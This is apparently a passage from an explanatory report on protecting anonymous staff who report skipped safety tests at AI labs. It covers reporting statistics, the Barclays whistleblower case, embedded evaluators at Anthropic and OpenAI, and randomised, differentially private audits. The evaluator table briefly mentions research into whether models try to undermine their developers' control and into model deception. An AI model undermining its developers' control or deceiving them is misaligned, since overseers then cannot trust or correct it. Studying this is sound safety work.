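In the same data, the median organisation at least partly substantiated 50% of named reports and 34% of anonymous ones. Both figures have barely changed since 2023. People tend to withhold their names in the kinds of case that are hardest to prove, so the gap doesn't mean that anonymous reporters are less honest.

| Type of report, all organisations in 2025 | Share that were anonymous | Share that investigators substantiated |
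|---|---|---|
| Data privacy and protection | 8% | 74% |
| Product quality and safety | 18% | 69% |
| Health and safety | 30% | 64% |
| Discrimination | 40% | 32% |
| Workplace civility | 43% | 48% |
| Human rights | 54% | 38% |

A skipped safety test most resembles the reports in the second row. NAVEX doesn't give separate substantiation rates for named and anonymous reports within each type, so it is unclear how much of the overall gap would remain between reports of the same type.

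The 34% also leaves out cases that investigators closed for lack of information. Suppose a company receives 100 anonymous reports, confirms 24, finds 46 to be wrong and closes the other 30 because nobody answers its questions. Its official rate is 24 out of 70, or 34%, although it confirmed only 24% of the reports it received. Anonymous reports are probably more likely to be closed for lack of information, since the investigator can't phone the reporter.

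These figures come from NAVEX, which sells hotlines and has a commercial interest in showing that anonymous reports are worth having. They describe organisations that use its software. NAVEX suggests that the share of anonymous reports that were substantiated rose slightly as return visits increased. If so, the rise in substantiation was too small to show in its rounded figures, which are 34% for both years. There appears to be no comparable data for AI developers alone.

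Investigators may also trust anonymous reports less. In an experiment by Guthrie, Norman and Rose (2012), heads of internal audit rated an allegation less credible when it was anonymous. If investigators then put less effort into such cases, they would be causing some of the gap in the NAVEX data. A handler who passes on only an instruction also avoids this problem, because the investigator never learns whether the reporter gave a name.

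### The Barclays letters

A rule against identifying anonymous reporters can fail if senior staff can get around it. In 2016 the chief executive of Barclays, Jes Staley, tried to identify the author of an anonymous letter even though the bank's policy protected anonymous whistleblowers. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks, later published a detailed chronology of the attempt.

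According to the PRA's *Final Notice* (2018), a Barclays board member received the letter on June 21, 2016. The writer, using the name "John Q. Public" and claiming to be a shareholder, raised concerns about a newly hired employee and about how Staley had dealt with those concerns at a previous employer. Staley had a copy within two days, although he was one of the people it complained about. A second letter with similar allegations, apparently from a group of employees, arrived on June 24.

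On June 28, Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the first letter. The next day, senior colleagues, including the head of compliance, advised him not to, and the search stopped. On July 8, Compliance told him that the allegations about the hiring process appeared to be unsubstantiated. He wrongly took this to mean that the letter no longer counted as a whistleblowing report. Three days later, he told the security team that he had clearance, and the team resumed the search.

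The postage on the envelope nearly exposed the author. Contacts in the United States found out the date, time and place the sender bought it, and what it cost. The security team then tried to get video footage of the purchase but failed, and never identified the author.

The PRA fined Staley £321,230, 10% of his annual income less a discount for settling early. A second fine from the Financial Conduct Authority brought the total to £642,430, the Law Gazette reported. Barclays also had to tell the regulators every year until the end of 2020 about any case in which it had tried to identify an anonymous whistleblower, according to the Bank of England.

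Barclays had a policy, experienced compliance staff and an explicit warning on record, but its security team took the chief executive's word that he had clearance. An AI company could prevent this by requiring its security team to get written approval from the people who run the channel before looking for a reporter. Those people should also keep the original submission to themselves, because a file's metadata can reveal when and where the reporter created it, much as the postage did for the Barclays letter.

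The case also shows why a company should protect every anonymous report in the same way. Staley thought the first letter fell outside the policy because its author claimed to be a shareholder. The compliance team made no such distinction, partly because it couldn't tell whether an anonymous author was an employee. Staley accepted that the policy might protect the author of the second letter, and the PRA said that a search for the first author could also have led to the second.

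### False reports and fairness to the accused

Barclays' policy had one exception, which allowed the bank to identify and discipline an anonymous reporter if its whistleblowing team found the allegations both false and malicious. Staley was convinced the first letter was an attack on a colleague, but he also believed some of the older allegations in it were true, which the PRA considered a reason not to dismiss it. Someone in his position is badly placed to judge a reporter's motives, so a company that wants this exception should let only the channel's staff apply it, and only after they have investigated.

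An AI company may not need an exception for unmasking liars where logs can settle the matter, such as whether a test was skipped. Unmasking a liar would also make honest reporters wonder how confident they have to be before reporting. The NAVEX figures don't measure how common such lies are, because they count both honest mistakes and malicious inventions as unsubstantiated.

The manager has a right to a fair hearing too. Before the company acts, the investigator should show the manager the launch record and the logs, point out the discrepancy and ask the manager to explain it. Under NRC policy, staff evaluating an allegation should similarly seek a response from the responsible parties where appropriate. The investigator can do all this without naming the reporter, because the evidence is the logs, which the manager can challenge directly.

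Being fair to the accused is harder when the only evidence is the reporter's word. If an anonymous reporter claims that a manager privately told a colleague to soften a conclusion, the manager can't question the reporter's memory or motives. The investigator can look for messages or other witnesses, but shouldn't recommend discipline if none turn up, even though some real misconduct will go unpunished.

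The methods that hide a reporter can also protect the accused manager's reputation. When an officer checks all 30 tests and interviews everyone who worked on them, colleagues don't learn who was accused.

### What a reply can say

Under SB 53, a large developer must update the engineer every month. The handler should write each update as though the manager will read it. Other compliance staff and company lawyers may have access to the case file, a court might later order the company to produce it, and somebody could look over the engineer's shoulder. The handler also can't be sure that the person who logs in is the engineer.

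| Possible sentence in an update | What it gives away or leaves out |
|---|---|
| "Thank you for the screenshot of the test log." | The reporter could open the log, which few people had done |
| "We have spoken to the colleague you mentioned." | The reporter and that colleague had probably discussed the problem |
| "We have completed our review and taken appropriate action." | It exposes nobody, but the engineer can't tell whether anyone checked the logs |
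| "We compared all 30 tests with the original logs. One was missing, and the team will run it before release." | It answers the report without repeating anything that only the reporter knew |

The last sentence is the best of these, and the company could send it unchanged to everyone involved in the launch. The handler may have to leave out what happens to the manager, since discipline is normally confidential. The engineer mostly needs to know whether the company will run the test.

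If the NRC has a reporter's contact details, it acknowledges each concern and explains how it reviewed and addressed it, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions About the Allegation Program*. It reviews anonymous concerns in the same way, but prefers to have a name because it may need to ask questions. Phoning risks exposing the reporter, since many NRC telephones display the caller's number and staff may write it down.

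A handler who sees a launch date in a report should reply within a day or two, if only to confirm that somebody will check the test before the launch. According to NAVEX, the median time to close a case rose from 21 days in 2024 to 28 in 2025, and SB 53 sets a monthly deadline. Both are too slow when a launch is a week away.

#### Summaries for the board

Directors need to know about serious reports, but a summary can identify the person who made a report even without naming them. On July 5, 2016, Staley received Barclays' monthly whistleblowing report, which listed two linked cases and briefly mentioned an anonymous letter about an employee's past behaviour. The PRA does not suggest that this summary prompted his second search, since he had already seen the first letter. But the episode shows how easily a routine summary can reach the person a report is about.

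Safety reports are particularly easy to recognise because they are so rare. The median organisation in the NAVEX data received 1.65 reports per 100 employees in 2025. At that rate, a lab with 3,000 staff would receive about 50 a year. In the median organisation, product quality and safety made up 1.85% of reports, which would be roughly one a year at the lab. An AI developer may well receive more, but the head of a department could probably still recognise a report from a line such as "biological testing: 1".

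The compliance team can group such reports into a broader category, such as "safety and security", and leave out the date and the team involved. It should check whether anyone due to receive a summary is accused in it. If a director needs the details to judge whether the company responded properly, a small committee of directors from outside management could read them in private. SB 53's quarterly rule may not allow this if it entitles every director to the original text.

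#### If the reply is inadequate

Suppose the officer replies that the launch record shows every test complete. The officer has evidently read only the false record, so the engineer can write back that somebody needs to compare it with the original logs. This corrects the investigation without revealing anything new about the sender, while adding more evidence would be riskier.

If that fails, the engineer can try another recipient. Anthropic lets reporters choose one, and an employee at another lab could ask a lawyer to approach a director. The remaining options are outside the company, such as the California Attorney General or the EU AI Office. The engineer should decide early how long to wait, because a regulator who hears of the problem the night before a launch can do little about it. The case number and copies of the replies are also worth keeping on a personal device. They could later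 help show that the company knew about the missing test, but they would also identify the engineer to anyone who found them.

The engineer may also be wrong. Sometimes a reply is unsatisfying because another team did run the test. A good handler would then say where to find the results, if the engineer can open them without attracting attention.

### Evaluators inside the labs

An outside evaluator who already works inside a lab might check the engineer's report without making any unusual request. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that AI companies give outside evaluators continuing access much like an employee's. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes his description of their role, which includes "to verify adherence to safety practices and commitments, report incidents". Investigating a skipped test that the framework requires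 would fit that role well.

Anthropic announced on October 15 that a team from METR had begun to receive such access (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The six evaluators work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require some redactions.

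Those redactions can be extensive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and tell readers that redactions had affected the evidence. If the same terms applied to a skipped test, METR could probably announce that Anthropic had breached its framework, but might not be able to name the test. That would suit the engineer, because naming the test would narrow the search for the source.

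OpenAI followed in November with four assessors. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names them as METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, all of which study how AI models behave. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mowshowitz (2026) agrees in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which quotes the pilot's terms at length, but he still welcomes the pilot.

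Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give more details. The table's last column is inferred from the published scopes, because none of these arrangements exists to handle staff reports.

| Evaluator | Published scope | Could it check the skipped biological test? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risk assessments with employee-like access | Probably, if its access includes the test logs |
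| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and the systems that monitor models | Probably not |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, over four months | Probably not |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of selected tests for problems such as deception, over six weeks | No, but it might notice a skipped deception test |
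| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models during training | Probably not |

If an evaluator at OpenAI heard about the skipped test, Transluce could ask for more access, but OpenAI would decide whether to grant it. Requesting a single biological test log the day after talking to the engineer would be as revealing as the compliance officer's email to the manager. Transluce has also promised to publish what it requests and what OpenAI refuses, which helps accountability but would give the manager another clue.

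Apollo Research can't publish information from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Asking OpenAI to confirm what the engineer said would reveal that an employee had said it. Independent proof is much safer for the source, and a careful investigator would look for it anyway. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so publicly and explain how that limits its conclusions.

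The terms do give Transluce one useful route to the board. It can take disagreements over access or redactions directly to the Safety and Security Committee, an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and the committee will receive its full, unredacted report. An evaluator who came across a breach during permitted work could presumably describe it in that report as an ordinary finding, without mentioning a tip.

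Staff who approach an evaluator in person are making a confidential report, not an anonymous one. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) links the October firings to a dispute over how staff may work with outside evaluators, so an engineer at OpenAI has reason to hesitate, unsure which conversations with an evaluator the company would allow. A message to an evaluator's company laptop might also leave a record that the employer can read.

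Gyges argues that METR isn't independent enough to be a meaningful check on Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's access. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. This is a practical worry for a reporter, because the evaluator may be a friend of the reporter's manager.

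Evaluators would protect sources best by comparing launch records with the original logs at every launch, whether or not anyone had reported a problem to them. The company would then see nothing change after the engineer's tip. But METR has only six people at Anthropic, who have other risks to assess, so they probably couldn't check every test before every launch.

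## Random audits as cover for individual reports

When auditors check every launch, an audit doesn't reveal that someone filed a report. But if they have too few people to do that, they have to choose what to check, and the company can learn from their choice. If auditors rarely visit a lab but arrive a few days after an engineer opened the record of a skipped test, the manager will assume that somebody reported it. If auditors also visit at random, the timing could be a coincidence.

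Suppose the lab thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody has reported the test, and knows that a report always triggers an audit. Let *q* be the chance of an audit when nobody has reported. Once the auditors arrive, the chance that somebody reported is

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × *q*)

The engineer had already objected in meetings, so if somebody did report, there is a 36% chance that it was the engineer. Multiplying this by the chance that somebody reported gives the chance that the engineer did, which was 7% before the audit.

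| Chance of an audit without a report | Working | Chance that somebody reported | Chance that the engineer did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.016) | 93% | 34% |
| 30% | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.24) | 45% | 17% |
| 90% | 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.72) | 22% | 8% |

The relevant audit rate is the one for the period in which the lab would expect a response to a report. A 30% chance of an audit each year is only about 3% each month. If the auditor always arrives within a month of a report, the lab's suspicion rises to almost 90%, much as in the first row. The auditor could spread its responses over the whole year, but its response to the engineer's report would then probably come after the launch, which is a week away.

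In Brazil's random audits of municipal spending, a municipality had a 1.3% chance of selection in any one lottery, but a chance of between 8.6% and 26.4% over a mayor's whole term, depending on the state, according to J-PAL, a research centre that studies anti-poverty programmes.

Inspectors can give people who report violations some of the same cover without choosing sites at random. The US Department of Labor's *Fact Sheet #44* explains that many of the department's wage investigations start with a complaint, while others target industries with high rates of violations. Investigators typically don't disclose why they chose an employer, and they are not allowed to disclose whether a complaint exists.

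### Why acting on every report can silence reporters

The economists Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) argue in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* that an authority should blur the link between reports and action. Their model has a principal who can intervene, an agent who may misbehave, and a monitor who sees what the agent does. In the engineer's case, the principal could be a regulator, the agent the manager, and the monitor the engineer.

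A regulator that responds too faithfully to reports can stop receiving them. If it intervenes only after a report, the manager can keep the engineer silent by threatening to retaliate after any intervention. With no report, the regulator does not intervene, and the manager never has to carry out the threat.

Suppose the manager threatens to block the engineer's $10,000 bonus if auditors arrive. If auditors always come after a report and come 2% of the time otherwise, reporting raises the engineer's expected loss by $9,800. If they come 30% of the time otherwise, the increase is $7,000. If they also follow up on only 60% of reports, the increase drops to $3,000, but the other 40% of reports are ignored. To keep the threat credible, the manager would also have to punish a silent engineer whenever a random audit occurred.

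Intimidation also makes the number of complaints a poor measure of misconduct. A regulator that hears nothing can't tell whether managers are behaving well or frightening their staff. Chassang and Padró i Miquel show that the regulator can still compare intervention policies using reports it can't verify, if it accounts for how each policy changes what people are willing to report.

#### Evidence from Bangladesh and Brazil

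In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) tested a related idea in a telephone survey of 2,245 workers at a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. For some workers, the survey system automatically recorded about two in every ten answers as complaints, whatever the worker said. A worker whose complaint leaked could then say that the system had generated it.

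Compared with asking directly, automatically recording some answers as complaints raised reports of physical harassment by 290% (from 1.5% of workers), sexual harassment by 271% (from 1.8%) and threatening behaviour by 45% (from 9.9%). The company can estimate the real rate by correcting for the automatic complaints. If 20% of answers are automatically recorded as complaints and 26% are complaints in total, the estimated real rate is (26 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 7.5%.

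In randomised response, an older method, respondents roll a die and answer "yes" on certain numbers regardless of the truth. Frightened people often ignore the instruction and answer "no". If enough do, a "yes" becomes incriminating again. Automatic recording avoids this because respondents can't opt out, but they have to trust whoever runs the survey.

An AI lab could use this method to ask all 3,000 staff whether they know of a required test that nobody ran. Suppose the system records exactly 600 randomly chosen answers as "yes", and five of the staff would truthfully say "yes". On average, one of those five would already be among the 600, so the lab would count about 604. It would learn that a few staff knew of a problem, and could check every test for the next launch. Anyone who obtained the individual answers would find that fewer than 1% of the "yes" answers were real. However, Boudreau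 and colleagues point out that a fixed number of automatic answers gives less protection than a varying one. With the number fixed at 600, a count of 604 would prove to the manager that at least four people had answered "yes".

Brazil's audits provide evidence closer to the engineer's situation. Muço (2019), *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, found that once the government announced a random audit of a municipality, the likelihood of a complaint rose to three or four times its earlier average. Both named and anonymous complaints increased. A complaint made after the announcement can't have caused the audit, so the person who made it can more easily deny doing so. Muço also suggests that people may complain because they expect somebody to listen, and the increase alone can't distinguish between the two explanations. Either would be a reason for an auditor to announce a lab visit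 early and invite reports before it begins.

### A guarantee about the sequence of audits

In July 2026, Richter and Kusner set out to quantify this kind of protection. In their model, an auditor receives confidential reports about several targets, such as companies, and chooses one to audit each round. After an audit, that target's count of pending reports resets to zero.

The adversary is the audited organisation, which wants to find out whether a particular report exists. It knows how the auditor makes decisions, sees the whole sequence of audits, and may know about every other report. Few managers would know this much, but a limit on what this adversary can learn also applies to anyone who knows less.

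The guarantee uses differential privacy, a mathematical standard for how much a published result can reveal about one person's data. Let *R* be the full set of reports and *R*′ the same set with one report added or removed. Let *M*(*R*) be the sequence of audits that results. The auditor's method satisfies (0, δ) differential privacy if

Pr[*M*(*R*) ∈ *A*] ≤ Pr[*M*(*R*′) ∈ *A*] + δ

for every such pair and every set *A* of possible audit sequences. In words, adding or removing one report can't change the probability of any pattern of audits by more than δ. The zero refers to a second parameter, ε, which would also let the probabilities differ by a multiplying factor.

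In the opening example, a report raised the chance of an audit from 2% to 100%, so δ was at least 0.98. With random audits 30% of the time, it was still at least 0.70. Richter and Kusner mostly use δ = 0.1, a much stricter standard.

#### What δ does for the reporter

Suppose the manager starts out thinking that the report is as likely to exist as not. A guess without any evidence is right half the time. The manager then watches the audits and uses some rule to decide whether the report exists. If it does, the rule detects it with probability *t*. If it doesn't, the rule raises a false alarm with probability *f*. The manager is right with probability

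½*t* + ½(1 − *f*) = ½ + ½(*t* − *f*)

The guarantee means *t* − *f* can't exceed δ, so the chance of guessing correctly improves by at most δ/2. With δ = 0.1, it rises from 50% to no more than 55%. The possible improvement is smaller if the manager already thinks one answer is more likely. If the manager thinks there is a 20% chance of a report, always guessing "no" is right 80% of the time, and watching the audits can raise that to at most 82%.

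The bound weakens if one person sends several reports. Removing each report changes the probability of any audit pattern by up to δ, so removing *k* reports changes it by up to *k*δ, and the manager's chance of guessing correctly can improve by *k*δ/2. With δ = 0.1 and five reports, that chance could rise from 50% to 75%. To limit the improvement to five percentage points for someone who sends five reports, the auditor would have to set δ to 0.02.

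An auditor can't easily limit how many reports an anonymous person sends, though one-time staff tokens would help. The auditor could also treat the engineer's later messages in the inbox as part of the original report. Leakage adds up in the same way when colleagues report separately. If three people on the team each send one report, the audits could reveal up to 3δ about whether anybody on the team reported, even though they reveal at most δ about each individual report.

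### Simple randomisation

An auditor that always chooses the target with the most reports gives reporters almost no protection. With ten targets and no reports, each has a 10% chance of being chosen. One report about a target raises its chance to 100%, so δ is at least 0.9. Choosing purely at random gives reporters perfect protection but ignores the reports.

A natural compromise is to choose at random with probability *p* and otherwise follow the reports. Suppose there are ten targets, δ is 0.1, and the only report concerns the engineer's lab. The lab's chance of selection is (1 − *p*) + *p*/10, compared with 1/10 if nobody had reported. The difference can't exceed δ:

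0.9 × (1 − *p*) ≤ 0.1, so *p* ≥ 0.889

The auditor must therefore ignore the reports and choose a lab at random at least 89% of the time. At that minimum, it picks one of the other nine labs and misses the reported one 0.889 × 0.9 = 80% of the time. If it always chose at random, it would miss the reported lab 90% of the time.

Richter and Kusner prove that this method cannot beat chance by more than δ, however many rounds are run. The most-reported target is no more likely to be selected with 500 reports than with one. The 80% is also a best case. In the setting they prove safe for any number of rounds, the method selects without using the reports 99% of the time and misses the most-reported target 89% of the time.

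Even in the best case, the engineer is somewhat exposed. A report doubles the lab's chance of an audit from 10% to 20%. A manager who initially saw a 20% chance that somebody had reported would raise it to 33% after seeing an audit. The manager's best guess is still that nobody did, so audits don't make the manager's guesses more accurate overall. But a manager can act on suspicion without thinking a report more likely than not. The guarantee limits how much audits help the manager on average, and a particular audit can still be more incriminating than that average.

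### Adding noise to the counts

Richter and Kusner propose disguising the counts instead. The auditor counts the reports about each target since the last audit and adds random noise to each count. It then audits the target with the highest noisy count. The noise hides a single report, but a target with a large enough lead is still likely to be audited.

In every round, the auditor draws a new random number *z* for each target from a bell curve centred on zero. The noise in round *t* combines that number with the earlier ones since the target's last audit:

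noise = *zₜ* + ½*zₜ*₋₁ + ⅜*zₜ*₋₂ + …

Each draw also affects later rounds, so the noise in neighbouring rounds is correlated. This matters because a report stays in the total round after round. If the auditor added fresh noise to the total each time, an observer could average much of it away, so the auditor would need much more noise. If the auditor added noise only to the new reports and then summed everything, the noise would accumulate. With either method, the noise would have to grow with the square root of the number of rounds, *T*. The weights in the formula are a compromise between the two methods.

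The standard deviation of each new draw is

σ = *M*_T / (2Φ⁻¹((1 + δ)/2))

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. *M*_T is the square root of 1² + (½)² + (⅜)² + …, with one term for each round. It grows only as √(log *T*), so σ does too. With δ = 0.1, σ is 6.3 for 100 rounds and 7.2 for 1,000.

The noise on the total is larger because it also includes the earlier draws. Its standard deviation is σ × *M*_T, which grows as log *T* and reaches about 10 reports after 100 rounds and 13 after 1,000. With either of the simpler methods, it would be about 40 and 126.

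#### The simulations

Richter and Kusner first simulated single decisions in which one target had up to 128 reports and the others had none. They ran 1,000 trials for each combination of 5 to 200 targets, a δ of 0.05, 0.1 or 0.2, and 100 or 1,000 rounds since each target's last audit. As the lead grew, mistakes became far less frequent with noisy totals but hardly changed with simple randomisation. With more targets, the leader needed a slightly larger lead.

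The table applies their formula to ten targets, with δ = 0.1 and 100 rounds since the last audit.

| Reports about the leading target (none about the others) | Chance that noisy totals select it | Chance that simple randomisation selects it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 11% to 20% |
| 8 | 28% | 11% to 20% |
| 16 | 54% | 11% to 20% |
| 32 | 93% | 11% to 20% |

The second simulation followed 50 targets for 1,000 rounds, with δ = 0.1. One target received an average of one report per round, and the others received 0.2 each. Across 100 runs, Richter and Kusner measured how many fewer pending reports the chosen target had than the most-reported one. Choosing by the noisy totals did nearly as well as ignoring privacy and always choosing the most-reported target, and much better than simple randomisation.

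That comparison is a little unfair to simple randomisation, which was set so cautiously that in nine runs out of ten it never used the reports. Under Richter and Kusner's own proof, it could have followed the reports about twice per run, though that would still have been close to chance. Richter and Kusner had no data from real audits.

### Few companies and few reports

The second simulation's auditor receives almost 11 reports per round, but the engineer's lab might receive only about one product safety report a year, so the engineer's report would probably be the only one pending about the skipped test. With ten targets, it would raise the lab's chance of an audit from 10% to about 12%. The manager could infer almost nothing from an audit about whether someone had reported, but the report would also do very little to trigger one.

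The method also gives every report equal weight, so the engineer's precise account of a missing biological test adds as much to the total as a complaint about a late form. The auditor could count a serious report as ten, but would then have to add ten times as much noise to give that report the same protection.

An auditor would also have few companies to choose from. If it covered five labs and visited one at random each month, each lab would get a visit every five months on average. Visiting all five on a fixed schedule would be simpler, since the choice of lab would then reveal nothing about whether someone there had filed a report. A known schedule gives a company time to prepare, but altering years of original test logs without leaving traces would be hard.

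### Teams and safety processes as audit targets

Richter and Kusner allow an audit target to be a team, a product line or a safety process instead of a whole company. If five labs each have 30 required tests, and each test is a target, the auditor has 150 possible targets. The guarantee then covers the choice of which test to audit. That choice endangers the engineer most, because an audit of biological testing points to a team of six, while any of the lab's 3,000 staff could have prompted an audit of the whole lab.

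But smaller targets each receive fewer reports. Chance alone would select the skipped test in one round in 150, and a single report would barely change that. The auditor could raise the chance of finding the problem by checking several targets per round, but the guarantee would need recalculating because the published method chooses only one.

Urgent reports create a harder problem. If the auditor promises that a report about a coming launch will always lead to a check before release, the auditor must also check launches with no report with probability at least 1 − δ. With δ = 0.1, that means checking at least 90% of them, as in the last row of the opening table. Skipping the other 10% would save little work, so the auditor might as well check every launch.

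No method of adding noise gets around this, because it follows from the definition of the guarantee. Checks that take little work, such as comparing a launch record with the original logs, should be routine. Random selection is better suited to investigations that take a lot of work and can wait. For example, an auditor might spend two weeks interviewing a team about whether managers pressure staff to soften their conclusions, and would have time to do that with only a few teams a year.

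If a problem is urgent and no routine check would find it, the auditor could let the reporter choose between an immediate audit, knowing it would increase suspicion, and leaving the report to the random system. The auditor would have to explain the odds honestly, since a 12% chance of an audit is much lower than most people expect when they report a danger.

### What happens once the auditor is inside

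The guarantee covers which target the auditor selects and when, but not what the auditor does there. If the auditor selects the lab at random but asks for the biological test log on the first morning, the manager has the same clue as before. Richter and Kusner warn that their method doesn't protect against an overly narrow audit, leaks from access logs, or retaliation based on other information.

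The auditor could separate selection from inspection, much as a company can separate the case handler from the investigator. Inspectors who never saw the reports would follow the same checklist at every target. Because their steps wouldn't depend on the reports, they couldn't weaken the mathematical guarantee. But they would find the skipped test only if the checklist told them to compare launch records with the original logs. Where the checklist isn't enough, the auditor would have to disguise its requests in other ways, such as asking for a whole quarter's records.

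The method also depends on an auditor everybody can trust with the real counts. Richter and Kusner suggest a public authority, an AI safety institute or a trusted outside evaluator. But an evaluator that works with a company's permission can't choose its targets freely, because the company could refuse or delay a visit. A public authority would need the legal power to enter without giving a reason. If nobody was trustworthy enough, randomness would have to be added to the reports before the auditor saw them, much as it was in the Bangladeshi survey.

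Managers also have to believe that the audits are random. A manager who doesn't will suspect the two people who objected in meetings, however likely it is that the audit was random. Boudreau and colleagues similarly say that their survey protects workers in the long run only if managers understand that a recorded complaint may be automatic. An auditor should therefore publish its method and begin random audits well before it invites reports. Then, when auditors arrive after the engineer's report, the manager will already have seen audits that took place without one.
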